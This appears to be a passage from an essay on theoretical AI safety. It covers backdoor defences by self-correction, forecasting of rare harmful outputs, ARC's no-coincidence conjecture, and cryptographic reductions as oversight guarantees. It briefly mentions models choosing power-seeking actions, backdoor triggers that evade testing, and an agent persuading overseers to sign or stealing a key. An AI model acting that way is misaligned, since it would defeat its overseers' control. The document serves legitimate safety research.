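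Goldwasser and colleagues count a defence as secure if it gives essentially the same answers whichever accurate model the attacker supplies, so that the attacker has almost no influence over any particular answer. The defender can check the model's average accuracy by testing it on labelled examples, but usually has to assume that the true labels, which the model is supposed to predict, have the right structure. The paper covers three kinds of structure, all for uniformly random inputs.

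The trick used modulo 7 does not work for linear functions of real numbers. If r is random within a bounded region, the distribution of x − r depends on x, and x − r may fall outside the region. The defence instead draws two random points on a straight line with x, so that each point alone is uniformly random in the region. The model's answers at these points determine a linear function along the line, and the defence evaluates that function at x. It repeats this several times and takes the median of the results.

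In high dimensions the two points are usually close together and far from x, so small errors grow by a factor of order n, the number of input variables. To get within δ of the right value everywhere, the model must be within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 10,000 input variables and δ = 1, the error on those inputs can be at most 0.000005. But the number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples.

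Polynomials of degree d need d + 1 points on the line, as in Lipton's method for permanents. The error then grows by a factor of order $(nd^2)^d$. Ignoring constants, this is about 700 million for n = 100 and d = 3. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a factor of $n$ to a power proportional to d is unavoidable in a closely related setting.

The strongest guarantee is for yes-or-no functions of n bits. Every such function is a weighted sum of parities, and the defence works if each parity in the sum has a weight of at least τ in absolute value. The defender queries the suspect model to find which parities have nonzero weight, then estimates their weights from fresh labelled data. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of parities, so the backdoor has practically no effect on the result.

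This covers decision trees of depth $\log_2 n$, for which τ is 2/n. Learning such trees from random examples appears to take more than polynomial time, while the defence is efficient. But the defence requires the suspect model to be wrong on at most a fraction $(\tau/12)^2$ of inputs. For n = 100, this is one in 360,000, so a model with 90% accuracy would make far too many errors to qualify.

### Labels without structure

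The defence can't work for arbitrary labels. Suppose a separate coin flip decides the right answer for each input, and the model answers "no" on some input x. Either "no" is right, or "yes" is right and an attacker changed the model's answer on x alone. The model responds identically to every query in both cases, and labelled examples help only if they include x. Goldwasser and colleagues prove more generally that when labels have no structure, querying the model helps no more than a similar number of ordinary labelled examples.

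In related work from 2024, Christiano and three co-authors let the attacker choose the true function as well as the backdoor, and let the defender read the model's code. They found that defence was possible in some cases, but that under cryptographic assumptions the defender fails for some functions even with the code.

Self-correction needs a rule for computing the answer to one question from the answers to several random questions. Practical tasks have some structure, since whether a tax return is fraudulent depends on what it contains, but nobody has found such a rule for tax returns. Even precisely defined problems may lack one. Bogdanov and Trevisan's *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2006) shows that a non-adaptive self-corrector is unlikely to exist for any NP-complete problem.

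Self-correction also preserves whatever a model does most of the time, so it can fix errors on rare inputs but not a model that has learned the wrong function. If the reporter in the vault is a human simulator, which outputs what a human observer would believe, the method would at best make it a more consistent human simulator. The defender is supposed to rule out such a model beforehand by measuring its average accuracy, but that requires true labels for typical inputs, which the developers don't have for plans that people can't evaluate.

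### Forecasting the riskiest query

If developers can't remove rare failures, they can still estimate how common they will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used tests on a few hundred queries to predict failures across tens of thousands. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a bad answer. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

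Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to shrink as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same number. Suppose that Q(100) is $10^{-6}$ and Q(1,000) is $10^{-4}$. Then −log Q(n), in base 10, falls by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases in n bring it to 1.78, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should produce a bad answer about 1.7% of the time. In practice, the method transforms the ten highest values in the test set and fits a straight line to them. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, explains why this pattern should be common but doesn't guarantee it.

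For the main experiments, a language model wrote requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their untuned base versions. They also tested whether different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would lead Claude to choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the transformed values. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

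| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold, dangerous substances | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Since the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

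Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation. In a smaller test that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

The forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that adversaries don't adapt to the model. A backdoor violates these assumptions. If its trigger phrase turns up in one test query in $10^{30}$, it won't appear among the ten riskiest test queries, but the attacker can still type it at will. More generally, UK AISI's alignment team argues in its research agenda that standard learning theory treats a model's remaining failures as random, whereas a sufficiently advanced model might choose where they occur.

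Several papers in 2026 built on the method without removing this limit. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) randomly divides 7,725 paraphrased harmful requests and uses 30% of them to make reliable forecasts about the rest. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes AI agents so that the same kind of extrapolation works better on their worst failures, but it also draws its test and deployment tasks from a single pool. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that jailbreaks, or even accidental changes in the inputs, can make catastrophic failures significantly more common. By September, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) had sorted the existing methods by whether the rare event comes from an unusual input or an unlucky random choice by the model.

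### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to estimate how likely rare failures are from a network's internal structure, without having to observe one. This assumes that a network's behaviour always has an explanation in its structure. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar principle for mathematics, that an outrageous coincidence always has a reason. In 2025, ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this principle into a precise conjecture about circuits.

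A reversible circuit is a network of logic gates in which no two inputs give the same output. A reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. A random circuit is extremely unlikely to have P. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about one chance in 1,024 of giving an output that does too. We would expect about 1,000 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is roughly $e^{-1024}$, or $10^{-445}$. Some circuits do have P for obvious reasons. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

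According to the conjecture, there is an efficient checking algorithm V that receives a circuit and a short hint, and behaves as follows:

- For every circuit with property P, some hint makes V accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no hint makes V accept.

V therefore has to accept every circuit with property P, however strange, but it can also accept some circuits without P, which makes its task much easier. For instance, V can accept any circuit whose mix of gates is far from random, since that might be a sign of P.

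If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC's researchers don't believe either. To see why, take a logical formula in n variables and build a circuit that acts on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. The circuit leaves all three unchanged if x satisfies the formula, and flips every bit of z if it doesn't. An input with z = 0 therefore gives an output ending in n zeros exactly when x satisfies the formula. So the circuit has property P only if the formula has no solution, and a V that made no errors could certify that there is none.

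Lattice reductions handle an unusual instance by converting it into a random one. ARC would instead look for a different distribution in which the unusual network is typical. In the agenda, "transforming worst-case instances into average-case ones" refers to this change of distribution. For example, a trained network's weights don't look random, but they may be a typical result of a certain training process, and a description of that process could serve as the hint. A single distribution works for every lattice instance of a given size, but each network may need its own, which someone has to find.

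The evidence for the conjecture is thin. In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC researchers report that when they generated small circuits with property P at random, the reason for the property was always obvious. They had first tried the idea on counting triangles in graphs, where a version of it is true but for uninteresting reasons. Two other researchers extended that result to permanents. One critic there argues that most true mathematical statements have no explanation beyond being true.

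Aaronson is also sceptical. He suspects that when a network has such an unlikely property, the reason may by default be "totally inscrutable and obfuscated". He and John Dunbar worked out which random neural networks the question makes sense for. In some common designs, a random network computes almost the same output for every input, so there is no coincidence to explain. Networks built from the ReLU function have this problem unless the designer subtracts a suitable constant from it. The conjecture was still open in December 2025, and no proof or refutation seems to have appeared since. The main addition is *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (March 2025), which shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

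A proof of the conjecture would show that the hints exist, but not how to find them. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. The conjecture could still hold for such a program, because a hint could contain the original program and the random choices used to scramble it. But nobody could recover that hint from the scrambled code. ARC therefore plans to watch networks during training and record their structure as it forms.

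In the 2026 essay *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director distinguishes two bets. The first is that explanations exist, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding them isn't much harder than training the network, which the director puts at less than 50%. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' own work obsolete. In ARC's agenda, the researchers acknowledge that they don't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of identifying structure.

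### Choosing systems that fail only by solving a hard problem

A defender of the original argument could accept all this and reply that premise 2 needs to hold only for the systems that developers choose to build. Ajtai proved a worst-case guarantee for random instances of only one problem, and cryptographers then built new schemes on that problem and its successors. AI developers could likewise look for designs in which even an occasional failure would yield a solution to a problem widely believed to be hard.

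The lattice theorems can already settle the dispute for some kinds of failure. Suppose an AI agent can transfer money only with its overseers' digital signature, and the signature scheme has a security proof based on the short integer solution (SIS) problem. If the agent could forge signatures for even a small share of random keys, we could use it to find short vectors in every lattice of a certain dimension. The overseers don't have to predict how the agent might attempt the forgery, or test typical attempts. At practical key sizes the proof guarantees little, but decades of failed attacks on lattice problems would still be evidence that forgery is hard.

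Complexity theorists hope to do something similar for an AI's answers. In the scheme behind the theorem IP = PSPACE, a weak verifier questions an all-powerful prover that may be lying, and catches any false claim with high probability. The proof rewrites the claim using polynomials, which also make self-correction possible. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* proposes using such tools to design ways for people or weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. Designers may also get more hard problems to choose from. In *Cryptography meets worst-case complexity*, Ilango and Lombardi (2025) argue that scrambling programs can serve as a general-purpose worst-case to average-case reduction for cryptography.

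### What the guarantee would leave out

This reply is incomplete because a reduction covers only the failures that its security definition includes. The agent that can't forge a signature might persuade an overseer to sign, or steal the key, and neither requires finding short lattice vectors. Regev's encryption scheme has a milder version of the same problem, since its proof doesn't cover attackers who can get chosen ciphertexts decrypted. Cryptographers were able to design schemes that resist such attacks because they could define the attacks exactly, but nobody can yet define exactly what it means for an AI to do what its developers intend. Aaronson, who would like theorems such as IP = PSPACE to help with alignment, points out that using them requires a mathematical statement to verify, and wonders whether finding one is "like, 90% of the problem".

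Developers could restrict an AI to tasks they can define, but the guarantee would then cover only those tasks, just as the theorems for module lattices cover the worst case only among module lattices. An AI that only does arithmetic modulo 7 would be easy to correct but of little use. Christiano rejects methods that make an AI uncompetitive, and Bowman's proposal is meant for the general-purpose systems that companies are already building.

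If premise 2 were true, the reduction from the worst case to the typical case would also make the typical case at least as hard as the worst case. If no method could align an AI in the worst case, no method could do it reliably in typical cases either. Researchers who take the typical-case approach are counting on their problem being easier, so they should hope that premise 2 is false unless the worst case turns out to be solvable.

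The two kinds of research may still be compatible simply because nobody knows which will be needed. *Returning to ARC* contains a guess of 20–30% for the chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. It describes the current empirical work as great and presents ARC's approach as a backup in case that work fails.
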